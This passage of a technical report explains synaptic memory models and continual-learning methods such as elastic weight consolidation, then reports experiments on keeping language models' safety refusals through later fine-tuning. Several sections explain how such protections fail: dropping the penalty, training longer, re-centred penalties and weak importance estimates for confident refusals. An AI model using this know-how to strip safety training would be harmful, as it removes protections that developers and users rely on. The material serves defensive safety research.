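A memory's decline follows a power law until the memory is old enough for even the deepest synapses to have had a fair chance of changing, and then becomes exponential. Adding levels delays the exponential decline, but it also leaves fewer synapses at each level, and the initial signal shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of levels. The best number of levels is about 5 for a thousand synapses and about 15 for a million.

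Fusi and colleagues estimate that a memory in a million synapses lasts about 14 hours if one event occurs every five seconds. That estimate uses $N^{2/3}$ and omits the constant in their formula. With the constant included, the lifetime for 15 levels is about 870 events, or a little over an hour, which is still more than a hundred times as long as in the fully responsive simple synapse. The exponent is also uncertain, since it comes from a fit to computed curves. In the later review, Fusi describes the cascade's forgetting as closer to $1/t$, which would make the lifetime grow as $\sqrt{N}$.

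The advantage does not depend on choosing exactly these probabilities. Fusi and colleagues searched by computer from random starting values and found nothing that beat the cascade across the whole range from a hundred to a hundred million synapses. Over narrower ranges, the best improvement was about 30%. They also tried a population in which each synapse had its own fixed $q$, so that some changed quickly and others slowly. It did better than identical simple synapses but worse than the cascade, because a synapse with a fixed $q$ cannot become more resistant after repeated strengthening.

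### Connected beakers

Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, found a way to slow forgetting further. They model a synapse as a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level of liquid in the first beaker represents the synapse's strength. Events that strengthen the synapse add liquid to that beaker, and events that weaken it remove some. The other beakers are hidden from the rest of the network and represent slower chemical processes inside the synapse.

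Strengthening the synapse raises the level in the first beaker, and liquid then flows through the tubes to the second, the third and so on until the levels even out. If later events drain the first beaker, liquid flows back into it from the fuller ones behind it. This two-way flow is the main difference from the cascade model, in which information about a memory does not return from slow processes to fast ones in this way.

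The sizes of the beakers and tubes determine how fast the memory fades. With a long row of identical beakers, the change in the first one decays as $1/\sqrt{t}$, as heat does when it spreads along a rod, but holding a memory for long would take an impractically large number of beakers. Merging them into fewer beakers, each twice as wide as the last, reduces the number needed but speeds up the decay to $1/t$. Also making each tube half as wide as the one before restores the $1/\sqrt{t}$ decay. The duration of this slower decay then grows exponentially with the number of beakers, so even a very long-lived memory needs only a modest number.

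The reason for wanting $1/\sqrt{t}$ lies in a limit on how slowly a bounded synapse can forget. Write the strength of a synapse as the sum of all past changes, each of size $+1$ or $-1$ and each multiplied by a factor $f(t)$ that shrinks with its age. If the changes are random and as often up as down, the variance of the strength is the sum of the squares of those factors:

$$f(1)^2 + f(2)^2 + f(3)^2 + \dots$$

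With $f(t) = 1/\sqrt{t}$ this becomes $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots$, which grows as the logarithm of the number of terms. If the factors shrank more slowly, as $1/t^a$ with $a < \tfrac{1}{2}$, the sum would grow much faster, and the strength would soon reach the limits of any physical synapse. The inverse square root is therefore the slowest power-law forgetting possible for a synapse with a small range of strengths.

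It also gives a lifetime almost proportional to $N$. If the synapse remembers changes up to some great age $T$, the ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{N}{t\,\ln T}}$$

which falls to 1 at $t = N/\ln T$. Leaving the logarithm aside, the step from forgetting curve to lifetime is general. If the ratio starts near $\sqrt{N}$ and falls as $t^{-k}$, it reaches 1 when $t = N^{1/(2k)}$. Decay as $1/t$ gives a lifetime of order $\sqrt{N}$, decay as $t^{-3/4}$ gives $N^{2/3}$, and decay as $1/\sqrt{t}$ gives $N$.

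For a million synapses, the formulas give these rough figures. The last row uses the idealised formula, with $T$ set to the lifetime.

| Kind of synapse | Signal-to-noise ratio at storage | Lifetime, in memories | How the lifetime grows with $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state, $q = 1$ | 1,000 | 7 | as $\ln N$ |
| Two-state, $q = 0.01$ | 10 | 230 | as $\ln N$ |
| Two-state, $q = 0.0027$ | 2.7 | 370 | as $\sqrt{N}$, if $q$ is reset for each $N$ |
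| Cascade, 15 levels | over 100 | 870 | as $N^{2/3}$ or $\sqrt{N}$ |
| Connected beakers | 300 | 88,000 | as $N/\ln N$ |

The gap in capacity widens as the number of synapses, $N$, grows. Benna and Fusi calculate that for a brain with $10^{14}$ synapses, their model could hold almost ten million times as many memories as one whose capacity grows as $\sqrt{N}$. Their model still works when each level of liquid can take only a few dozen values, and the slowest beaker needs only two. The beakers and tubes can also differ considerably from their ideal sizes.

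The hidden beakers also make a synapse's resistance to change depend on its past. In one simulation, Benna and Fusi strengthened a synapse 5 times and then weakened it once, and the weakening lasted. They then strengthened it 50 times and weakened it twice. The strength fell to about the same point as before but soon recovered, because the 50 strengthenings had filled the beakers further down the row, which then refilled the first. A brief opposing change can therefore appear to work and then wear off after it ends.

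*A memory frontier for complex synapses* (Lahiri and Ganguli, 2013) derives an upper bound on the signal-to-noise ratio of a memory for a very broad class of synapses that have two strengths and $M$ internal states. As Fusi explains it, the bound starts at about $\sqrt{N}$, declines slowly until about $M$ memories have arrived, and then falls as $1/t$. So no synapse in this class can keep a memory after more than about $M\sqrt{N}$ others have arrived.

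That bound is high if $M$ is large, and $M$ grows quickly with the number of internal variables in a synapse. Ten beakers with 40 possible levels each have about $10^{16}$ combinations. However, the bound is calculated from the best possible ratio at each memory age separately. A design that is ideal for young memories may be poor for old ones, so there may be no single synapse that reaches the bound at every age.

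### When every event pushes the same way

All these lifetimes depend on the assumption that later memories are random, unrelated to one another and balanced between strengthening and weakening synapses. There are reasons to accept this assumption for a brain. Benna and Fusi argue that a brain probably strips out what it already knows before storing an experience, so that what remains looks random. Elliott uses balance as a stand-in for how neurons regulate their own plasticity. Zenke and Laborieux point out that without any balance, synapses would soon end up at their maximum or minimum strength.

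The models differ in how well they tolerate an imbalance between events that strengthen a synapse and events that weaken it. Fusi and colleagues tested streams with up to three events in one direction for each event in the other. Simple synapses with many possible strengths lost most of the benefit of the extra strengths. Cascade synapses also forgot sooner, but their memory lifetime still grew as a power of $N$, and adjusting the probabilities of moving to deeper states to match the imbalance removed almost all of the loss. The beaker model is more sensitive, and even a fairly small imbalance substantially lowers its signal-to-noise ratio for memories of every age. A synapse could compensate by making smaller changes in the more common direction, but only if the mix of events stayed reasonably steady.

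The order of experiences affects forgetting, as does their balance. Real experiences come in runs, such as a winter of driving on snow, and Fusi calls such correlations over time highly disruptive. They make a network forget 0s and 1s during a long session of 2s and 3s. However, a run that eventually ends is a milder test than pressure that never reverses.

The extreme case is a stream of events that all push in the same direction. The calculations below are this report's own and apply the published rules to that case.

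Start with the idealised synapse that forgets as $1/\sqrt{t}$. After 100 random changes, its strength has typically moved by

$$\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{100}} \approx 2.3$$

times the effect of a single change. If all 100 push the same way, nothing cancels, and the movement is

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 18.6$$

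After 10,000 changes, the two figures are about 3 and 199, unless the synapse has already reached its limit. The slow forgetting that protects an old memory also preserves each small change that weakens it, so these changes add up.

In the cascade model, take a strong synapse at level 10, in a cascade with more levels below, and let every event from now on push it to weaken. Each event succeeds with probability $1/2^9$, so the average number needed is

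$$\frac{1}{q_{10}} = 2^9 = 512$$

The wait varies widely by chance. In a large group of such synapses, half would have weakened after about 355 events, 63% after 512, and 98% after 2,000. This kind of protection delays directed change but does not prevent it, although each further level doubles the average wait.

The same synapse holds its state much better under a balanced stream of events, because only half of them oppose it. The other half, which are absent under one-way pressure, push it to strengthen. Each of these is as likely to move it down to level 11 as an opposing event is to flip it.

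What happens after the flip is worse for the old memory. The synapse lands at level 1 of the weak state, and further weakening events now drive it deeper there. On average it needs

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 256 = 511$$

more of them to reach level 10. From that point, restoring the original strength would take an average of 512 events in the opposite direction. The mechanism has no means of telling a good lesson from a bad one, and it comes to protect the new state exactly as well as it protected the old.

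These numbers don't predict how language models will behave, because each event here is one push on one synapse with two strengths, while a fine-tuning step adjusts many finely graded weights by different amounts. The distinction between scattered and directed pressure still applies. Fine-tuning on invoices is unlikely to push consistently against a model's refusals, so its effect on them may partly resemble that of the random stream, whereas a dataset full of answers to harmful requests pushes against them repeatedly. Zenke and Laborieux note that the changes in ordinary network training are neither balanced nor uncorrelated, and suggest this may be one reason the cascade model has had limited success in deep networks.

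By the same calculation, a synapse that starts at level 1 needs an average of 511 supporting events to reach level 10, almost exactly the number of opposing events that will then undo it. If safety training worked by these rules, a developer would need about as much consistent training to protect a weight as someone else would need to change it.

Fusi and colleagues suggest that a chemical signal released during a dramatic experience could raise a synapse's chance of moving to a deeper level to nearly 1, so that a single experience leaves a lasting memory. At a chance of 1, a synapse would get from level 1 to level 10 in nine events. An engineer could program an equivalent signal into the training of an artificial network and drive weights as deep as desired. At level 20, a weight would withstand about 524,000 opposing events on average. But it would be just as slow to learn anything useful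 that required the opposite change, so a developer who treated every weight this way would have a model that hardly anyone could adapt. The signal is therefore worth using only on weights that the safety disposition depends on, which the developer would first have to identify.

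## Protecting important weights in artificial neural networks

To protect only the weights that an old skill depends on, an engineer first has to find them. Researchers in continual learning usually do this by estimating how much the old skill depends on each weight, a number called an importance weight. They then make the important weights harder to change.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced the best-known method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They cite the studies of long-lived dendritic spines as evidence that brains keep skills by making some synapses less plastic. EWC imitates this with a penalty that grows as a weight moves away from its old value, and grows faster for weights that are important to the old task. It should work if the new task has a good solution close to the old one, which is likely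 in a large network because many different settings of the weights perform equally well.

### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Suppose a network has learned task A from data $D_A$ and will now learn task B from data $D_B$. Treat the weights $\theta$ as unknown quantities, and training as a search for their most probable values given all the data. If the datasets are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) + \text{constant}$$

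The term $\log p(D_B \mid \theta)$ measures how well the weights account for the new data, and equals the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, $-L_B(\theta)$. All the information from task A is in $p(\theta \mid D_A)$, the probability of each setting of the weights given the old data. A network that kept this distribution could learn task B without seeing the old data again. For a large network, the distribution is too large to store, so EWC approximates it.

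The approximation starts from $\theta^*$, the weights at the end of training on task A. The old loss is close to a minimum there, so it has almost no slope and rises on all sides like the inside of a bowl:

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \text{constant} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sum_j H_{ij}\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)(\theta_j - \theta^*_j)$$

The numbers $H_{ij}$ describe the curvature of the bowl that approximates the loss around $\theta^*$. The Laplace approximation uses this bowl to replace the true distribution over the weights with a bell curve centred on $\theta^*$. Near a minimum, the curvature roughly equals the Fisher information, which is easier to compute because it requires only slopes.

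A network with $n$ weights has $n^2$ of these numbers, or $10^{18}$ for a billion weights. EWC therefore keeps only the $n$ numbers on the diagonal, where $i = j$, and ignores every interaction between weights. For weight $i$ the number is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta = \theta^*}$$

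To estimate $F_i$, we take an old input $x$ and sample an output $y$ from the model's own probabilities. We then measure how fast the log-probability of $y$ changes as weight $i$ changes, square that rate, and average the squares over many inputs and outputs. A large $F_i$ means a small change in the weight would noticeably change the model's predictions.

Reversing the signs and dropping the constants gives the loss that EWC minimises:

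$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$$

The factor $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts against the new one, and researchers usually choose it by trial and error.

The diagonal approximation can overestimate or underestimate the harm from changing weights. For example, two weights that affect the output only through their sum could have a Fisher matrix whose four entries are all 1. Raising one weight by $d$ and lowering the other by $d$ leaves the output unchanged, but with $\lambda = 1$ the penalty is $d^2$. Raising both by $d$ increases the old loss by $2d^2$, but the penalty is again $d^2$. For image-generating models, *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) instead proposes penalising movement along one direction that combines all the weights.

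### An example with two weights

Consider a network with only two weights. Training on the old task left them at $(0, 0)$, with importance weights of 100 and 1, so the old loss is $\frac{1}{2}(100\,\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$. The new task's loss is $\frac{1}{2}[(\theta_1 - 1)^2 + (\theta_2 - 1)^2]$, which is lowest at $(1, 1)$. With $\lambda = 1$, EWC minimises the sum of the two. Setting the slope to zero for each weight gives

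$$(\theta_1 - 1) + 100\,\theta_1 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta_1 = \tfrac{1}{101} \approx 0.01$$

$$(\theta_2 - 1) + \theta_2 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta_2 = 0.5$$

The table compares this with training without a penalty and with penalties that treat both weights alike.

| Training on the new task | Final weights | Old-task loss | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (1, 1) | 50.5 | 0 |
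| Equal penalties of strength 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 12.6 | 0.25 |
| Equal penalties of strength 18.7 | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| EWC | (0.01, 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.62 |

The new-task loss starts at 1. If all weights are penalized equally, and strongly enough to protect the old task as well as EWC does, almost no new learning is possible. EWC does better because it lets $\theta_2$ move, which raises the old-task loss only slightly. It still learns only part of the new task, but a real network would usually have many more unimportant weights to learn with.

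At $(0.01, 0.5)$, the pull of the springs balances the push of the new task, so further training on the same data moves the weights no further. The new task would have to push a hundred times as hard to move $\theta_1$ halfway to 1. Cascade synapses, by contrast, eventually change under steady pressure in one direction.

However, anyone who sets $\lambda$ to zero gets the results in the first row of the table. The old values and importance weights are stored in the training program, not in the network. EWC therefore protects a skill only if whoever runs the later training chooses to use EWC.

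### Handwritten digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on images of handwritten digits. For each new task, they chose a new random shuffle of the pixels and applied it to every image, so the network had to learn to recognise the digits afresh. Ordinary training quickly destroyed performance on the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to all weights equally preserved more of the performance on the first task but prevented the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned a series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors, whereas earlier methods had coped with about two tasks.

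They then trained a single network on sets of ten Atari games, moving from game to game and sometimes returning to an earlier one. They capped the score for each game at 1, which is human level, so the highest possible total was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the network learned to play several games, though not as well as ten separate networks would have. Besides the penalty, the system also helped the network by storing recent experience from each game for replay, reserving a few weights for each game, and including a component that recognised which game was being played.

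Loke, Quadri and colleagues replicated the early digit experiments, which were easy tests, in a 2025 paper also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They too found less forgetting with EWC, so the basic effect is real, but they could not fully match the original accuracy. Over ten shuffled-pixel tasks, EWC clearly helped only on the first task. When they followed the original rule for stopping training, training on most tasks ended after about two passes through the data because the network was already forgetting earlier tasks.

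### Other ways to measure importance

EWC calculates importance after training on a task has ended. Synaptic Intelligence, which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli introduced in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017), measures it during training. Each time a weight moves, it contributes to the change in the loss by an amount equal to the slope of the loss times the distance moved. Synaptic Intelligence adds up these contributions for each weight separately:

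$$\omega_k = -\int g_k(t)\,\theta_k'(t)\,dt, \qquad \Omega_k = \frac{\omega_k}{\Delta_k^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $g_k$ is the slope, $\theta_k'$ is the speed at which the weight moves, and $\Delta_k$ is the distance between its start and end values. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The result, $\Omega_k$, replaces $F_k$ in the penalty.

A simple case shows why the formula divides by $\Delta_k^2$. If the loss is quadratic in a weight, with curvature $a$, and training moves the weight a distance $d$ to the minimum, the loss falls by $\frac{1}{2}ad^2$. Dividing by $d^2$ gives $\frac{1}{2}a$, so in this case Synaptic Intelligence recovers the same curvature as EWC, apart from a constant factor that $\lambda$ can absorb. In a real network the two differ because Synaptic Intelligence reflects the whole path of training and EWC only the end point. Zenke and Laborieux report that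 the two methods reduce forgetting by similar amounts.

Memory Aware Synapses, a 2018 method by Aljundi and colleagues, measures how much a small change in a weight alters the size of the network's output:

$$\Omega_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \lVert f(x;\theta)\rVert_2}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

where $f(x;\theta)$ is the list of raw scores that the network gives to the possible answers. The calculation needs no correct answers, so it can use any relevant inputs. That could suit a developer with many harmful prompts but few model refusals to go with them. Like EWC, it also works on a finished model, whereas Synaptic Intelligence needs a record kept throughout the original training.

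### Weights with a memory of their past

Some researchers have instead put models of complex synapses directly into artificial networks. Zenke and Laborieux describe a 2018 experiment in which Kaplanis and colleagues gave every weight the connected beakers of Benna and Fusi's model. The network alternated between two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and catching falling blocks. With the beakers, it relearned each task faster when that task returned. An ordinary network could not relearn to balance the pole after learning to catch. However, the experiment measured how quickly the network relearned, and a language model that quickly relearns to refuse harmful requests may still answer some before it has relearned.

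In 2021, Laborieux and colleagues adapted the cascade model to networks whose weights can be only $+1$ or $-1$. Training such a network requires a hidden number for each weight, and the number's sign sets the weight. Repeated pushes in one direction move the hidden number further from zero, and the team found that this distance indicates how important the weight is. They therefore shrank any update that would pull a large hidden number back towards zero. The network matched EWC on shuffled-pixel digits without needing a signal to mark when one task ended and another began.

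Bayesian metaplasticity extends this idea to weights that can take any value. Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, give each weight a best estimate $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, like a measurement with an error bar. Their method, called MESU, changes the estimate by

$$\Delta\mu = \sigma^2\left(\frac{\mu_0 - \mu}{N\sigma_0^2} - \frac{\partial C}{\partial \mu}\right)$$

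where $C$ is the loss on the current data. The variance $\sigma^2$ acts as the weight's own learning rate, so uncertain weights change quickly and well-established ones slowly. The first term in the brackets draws the weight gently back to the value assumed before any training, $\mu_0$, which has an uncertainty of $\sigma_0$. This makes the network forget data older than a chosen window of length $N$.

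MESU forgets older tasks by design. A similar Bayesian method that lacked this forgetting became so rigid over 200 shuffled-pixel tasks that its accuracy on new ones fell to about 70%. On the tasks within its window, MESU reached 91.4%, compared with 88.5% for a version of EWC and 87.0% for Synaptic Intelligence. But safety training comes before the customer's fine-tuning, so it would be among the first things to drop out of the window unless the developer had a way to exempt it.

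Work on such methods continues. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) applies uncertainty to two-valued weights. Aguilar, Zainal and Kavehei (2026), in *Metaplasticity as adaptive gradient preconditioning for incremental learning*, keep a running average of the Fisher information and use it to scale down each update. Their method, SynGAP, multiplies the update to weight $i$ by

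$$g(F_i) = 1 - \tanh\big(c\,(F_i + \delta)\big) + \epsilon$$

where $\delta$ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable, and the method keeps adjusting $c$ to the average Fisher information across all the weights. The factor is close to 1 for unimportant weights and falls towards the small number $\epsilon$ for important ones, so no weight freezes completely.

SynGAP and MESU slow changes to a weight, but neither pulls it back to its old value as EWC does. In the two-weight example, if such a method applied only 1% of each update to $\theta_1$, the weight would take a hundred times as many steps to reach 1, but the old-task loss would still end at 50.5. Slowing may be enough for a short round of harmless fine-tuning, but someone who wants to undo the old training can train for longer.

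The methods also differ in how closely they follow biology.

| Method | Biological idea behind it | Main departure from biology |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | Synapses that matter to a skill become less plastic | Calculates importance in a separate phase, and a real synapse has no obvious way to do so |
| Synaptic Intelligence | A synapse keeps a record of its own changes | Needs a signal that a task has ended |
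| Memory Aware Synapses | Important synapses resist change | Needs to know how each weight affects the whole network's output |
| Kaplanis and colleagues | The connected-beaker model, copied directly | Ordinary machine-learning updates drive the synapses |
| Laborieux and colleagues | The cascade model | The hidden number can grow without limit |
| MESU | The hypothesis that synapses track their own uncertainty | Makes the network forget on a schedule that the engineer sets |
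| SynGAP | Metaplasticity | Scales each weight's plasticity by an average over the whole network |

Of the two standard penalties, Synaptic Intelligence is the more plausible model of a synapse, because each synapse could keep its own record of how important it is. But a closer resemblance to biology doesn't necessarily bring better protection. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) pulls important weights back toward their old values. This pull is the least lifelike part of the method, but it stops steady pressure on the weights from gradually removing the protection.

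### When does a task end?

EWC and Synaptic Intelligence update their penalties at the end of a task, so someone has to mark where each task ends. Lässig, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues call this biologically implausible in *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization* (2023), because natural experience rarely has clear divisions. Relying on task boundaries can also cause practical problems. When Bonnet and colleagues cut eleven image-recognition tasks into 16 pieces each and cycled through them, EWC and Synaptic Intelligence became much less accurate, while MESU still performed well.

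Researchers have found several ways to avoid needing task boundaries. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) uses a version of EWC that recalculates importance every 10,000 steps. In Lässig and colleagues' network, each input activates only a small share of the neurons and changes only those neurons' connections. Extra connections keep the active groups consistent. Without using task boundaries, the network did about as well as EWC and Synaptic Intelligence on pairs of digits. It protects old skills mainly by keeping them apart, much as separate dendritic branches do in the mouse cortex.

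The criticism matters less for safety training because the developer knows when that training ends. It is harder to decide whether the penalty should keep pulling weights toward their original values after later updates. McCaffary (2021), in *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that Huszár questioned whether the elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalty suits more than two tasks. After task B, Bayes' rule calls for a single penalty centred on the newest weights, with the importance from tasks A and B added together. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) explains that the original EWC keeps a separate set of old weights for every task, while Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses re-centre their penalties on the newest weights after each task.

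Moving the springs makes the penalty vulnerable to repeated pressure. Suppose the new task in the two-weight example comes back again and again. After each round, the method reattaches the springs to the current weights and adds 1, the new task's own curvature, to each importance weight. After $n$ rounds, the important weight has reached

$$\theta_1 = \frac{n}{100 + n}$$

This is 0.01 after one round but 0.5 after a hundred. With the springs fixed at the original weights, it would stay at 0.01 after any number of rounds. Bayes' rule gives older evidence no special priority, so enough new evidence can outweigh it. A developer who wants safety training to take precedence over all later training would have to depart from Bayes' rule and keep the original springs.

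### How reliable are the importance estimates?

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a weakness in their own method, EWC, by adding random noise to the weights of a network that had learned one Atari game. Noise shaped to spare the weights EWC estimated to be important did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the estimates were useful. But noise confined to changes that EWC estimated would not affect the output at all did as much harm as the shaped noise, which showed that EWC had wrongly rated some changes as harmless.

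In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026), Liu and Chang identify another cause of error. Many versions of EWC calculate importance using only the correct answer to each training example. The importance of a weight in the network's last layer is then proportional to $(1 - p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. This factor is 0.01 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.0001 at $p = 0.99$, so the better the network has learned something, the less EWC protects it. If a model refuses dangerous requests with near certainty, EWC calculated this way could leave the weights behind those refusals almost unprotected.

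Liu and Chang fix this by reversing the signs of the network's output scores while calculating importance, so that confident correct answers count heavily. In one test, a network learned 50 kinds of images and then ten further batches of five, with no stored examples. Its final accuracy was 5.8% with standard EWC and 58.9% with the correction. When the network learned the same 100 kinds in 20 equal batches, the correction raised accuracy less, from 5.3% to 17.2%. They also found that Memory Aware Synapses makes the opposite mistake by protecting weights that produce strongly negative scores, even though slightly changing the likelihood of an already unlikely answer hardly affects what the network does.

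The full definition of the Fisher information also reduces the problem, because it averages over all the answers the network might give. The factor then becomes $p(1 - p)$, which at $p = 0.99$ is about a hundred times larger than the shortcut's. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five ways of calculating it on a sequence of five image tasks. EWC's average accuracy was 84.9% with the exact calculation, 84.6% with the exact calculation on only 500 old examples, and 83.4% with the most common shortcut. Training without EWC gave 69.5%. On an easier test with digits, the best $\lambda$ for the common shortcut was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact calculation. Researchers who copy $\lambda$ from a paper that used a different calculation may therefore make EWC look worse than it is.

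*Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of emotion recognition from brain recordings, argues that noisy data can also distort the estimates by inflating the importance of weights that respond to noise and obscuring those that matter. However, even a rough estimate is much better than none. In *Fishers for Free?* (2025), replacing the Fisher information with a running average of squared slopes, a by-product of ordinary training, still worked significantly better than penalizing all weights equally.

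### Penalties compared with replay

Replay, which mixes stored examples of the old task into the new training, often preserves skills better than importance penalties do. Aguilar and colleagues tested both on 100 kinds of images, introduced ten kinds at a time. Final accuracy was 17.6% with replay and 6.8% with an online version of EWC, about the same as the 6.6% from ordinary training. Training on all 100 kinds at once gave 67.8%. On a second test, with 50 kinds of objects, accuracy was 67.2% with replay, 59.0% with ordinary training and 40.5% with EWC. McCaffary cites earlier experiments by Kemker and colleagues in which EWC also failed when new classes arrived one after another.

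These results are compatible with van de Ven's 84.9% because the tests differed. Van de Ven's network was always told which task it faced, so it only had to choose between two kinds of image. Aguilar and colleagues' network had to choose among every kind it had seen. That requires learning to tell old kinds from new ones, and a penalty gives the network no chance to compare them. A language model is closer to this harder case, because requests don't come with a label showing whether they call for a refusal or for the skill the customer has just taught.

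Replay also measures the old loss directly, whereas a penalty relies on an approximation made at one point, which becomes less accurate as the weights move away. But replay requires keeping the old data and being allowed to use them. Liu and Chang agree that methods with stored examples usually do better, but they consider direct comparisons misleading because privacy rules or limited storage can rule such methods out. EWC needs no old data during the new training, only two extra numbers for each weight: its old value and its importance.

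The brain seems to replay experiences without storing a copy of them. In *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* (2022), Golden, Delanois and colleagues simulated this in a small network of neurons that communicate in brief pulses. The network learned to seek some patterns of food particles and avoid others. After it learned a second task with different patterns, its score on the first fell from 0.70 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. In another run, the experimenters alternated short periods of the second task with simulated sleep, in which they cut off the network's input and stimulated its inner neurons at random. The stimulation reactivated connections that were still strong from the first task and strengthened them again. The network finished with 0.70 on the first task and 0.68 on the second. Sleep had to come before the new training had done too much damage,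 because it could only restore connections that still held some of the first task.

Engineers can combine replay with importance weights, and SynGAP's success depends on both. The method, which stores old examples and replays them, reached 27.3% accuracy on the test with 100 kinds of images. When Aguilar and colleagues removed the part that slows changes to important weights, accuracy fell to 17.6%, the same as with replay alone. On the test with 50 kinds of objects, SynGAP scored 68.7% and replay scored 67.2%, a difference within the variation between runs. Metaplasticity can therefore improve on replay, but these experiments give no reason to think it can replace replay.

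## Fine-tuning experiments in which the trainer tries to keep the model safe

Replay usually preserved old image-recognition skills better than importance penalties did, and much the same is true in language models when the old skill is refusing harmful requests. In December 2025, Alssum and colleagues ran the most direct test, comparing EWC with other continual-learning methods in hosted fine-tuning.

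### EWC on a language model

The team started with the base version of Llama-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, and did the safety training themselves. Half of their 10,000 training examples were harmful requests paired with detailed refusals. The other half were harmless requests that sound harmful, which discourage a model from refusing everything alarming. They then fine-tuned the model on one of three harmless tasks: solving maths word problems, judging whether film reviews were positive, or writing Python code. Afterwards they gave it harmful prompts from three public test sets and used a second model to judge whether each response was unsafe.

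After ordinary fine-tuning on harmless maths problems, the model gave harmful responses to 66.0% of harmful prompts. The rate was 46.4% after the code task and 6.2% after the film reviews. EWC reduced the rate to 44.8% on the maths task and 8.7% on the code task. However, after fine-tuning on code with EWC, the model solved only 8.5% of test programming problems at the first attempt, compared with 20.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

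The penalty looks too weak for maths, where accuracy fell by only one percentage point, and too strong for code. A provider could search for the right strength for each customer, but this would take several training runs. Errors in EWC's importance estimates may also have contributed, but the experiment does not separate these explanations.

EWC had similarly mixed results in a second test. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three newer models on four harmless tasks in turn: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, EWC lowered the harmful-response rate of Qwen2.5 from 36.7% to 17.4%, but that of Llama-3.1 only from 44.2% to 40.2% and that of Qwen3 from 16.6% to 14.1%. Bach and colleagues write that EWC made Llama-3.1 less safe, but these figures show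 a slight improvement. On a more varied set of harmful prompts, Llama-3.1 did answer more with EWC (31.0%) than without (27.8%), though the difference is smaller than the variation in the EWC results. EWC barely reduced these models' task performance, perhaps because the penalty was weaker.

### Preserving behaviour directly

During fine-tuning, several of the other methods that Alssum and colleagues tried compare the model's behaviour, rather than its weights, with the safe model's.

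In dark experience replay, the provider stores some harmful prompts along with the raw scores that the safe model gave to every possible next token as it refused. Fine-tuning then minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{user}}$ is the loss on the customer's data, $x$ is a stored prompt, $z$ is its stored scores and $f_\theta(x)$ is the scores that the model gives now. Plain replay trains the model only on the words of a refusal. The scores also record which other replies the safe model nearly gave and which it had all but ruled out. The store was small, equal to 5% of the customer's data, or 250 examples for the maths task.

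Gradient projection uses stored safety examples in another way. The gradient is the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the weights the opposite way. The method calculates one gradient for the customer's data, $g_{\text{user}}$, and one for the stored examples, $g_{\text{safe}}$. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps the customer's task would raise the safety loss, so the method removes the conflicting part:

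$$g_{\text{user}} \leftarrow g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}\; g_{\text{safe}}$$

For example, suppose a model has two weights, with $g_{\text{user}} = (-2, 1)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (1, 0)$. The dot product is $-2$ and the corrected gradient is $(0, 1)$. The two losses would move the first weight in opposite directions, so it stays where it is, and the second weight moves as the customer's task requires.

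Distillation needs no stored safety examples. The provider runs a frozen copy of the safe model on the customer's data and penalises the model being trained when its final internal state differs from the copy's. If the model keeps processing ordinary text as it did before, its refusals may survive too.

Alssum and colleagues also tested refresh learning, which adds a brief unlearning step to replay, and a form of model merging. For each weight, the merging method keeps the larger of two changes from the base model, the one measured after safety training or the one measured after fine-tuning. The table gives percentages for all these methods on harmless data.

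| Method | Maths: harmful responses | Maths: accuracy | Reviews: harmful responses | Reviews: accuracy | Code: harmful responses | Code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
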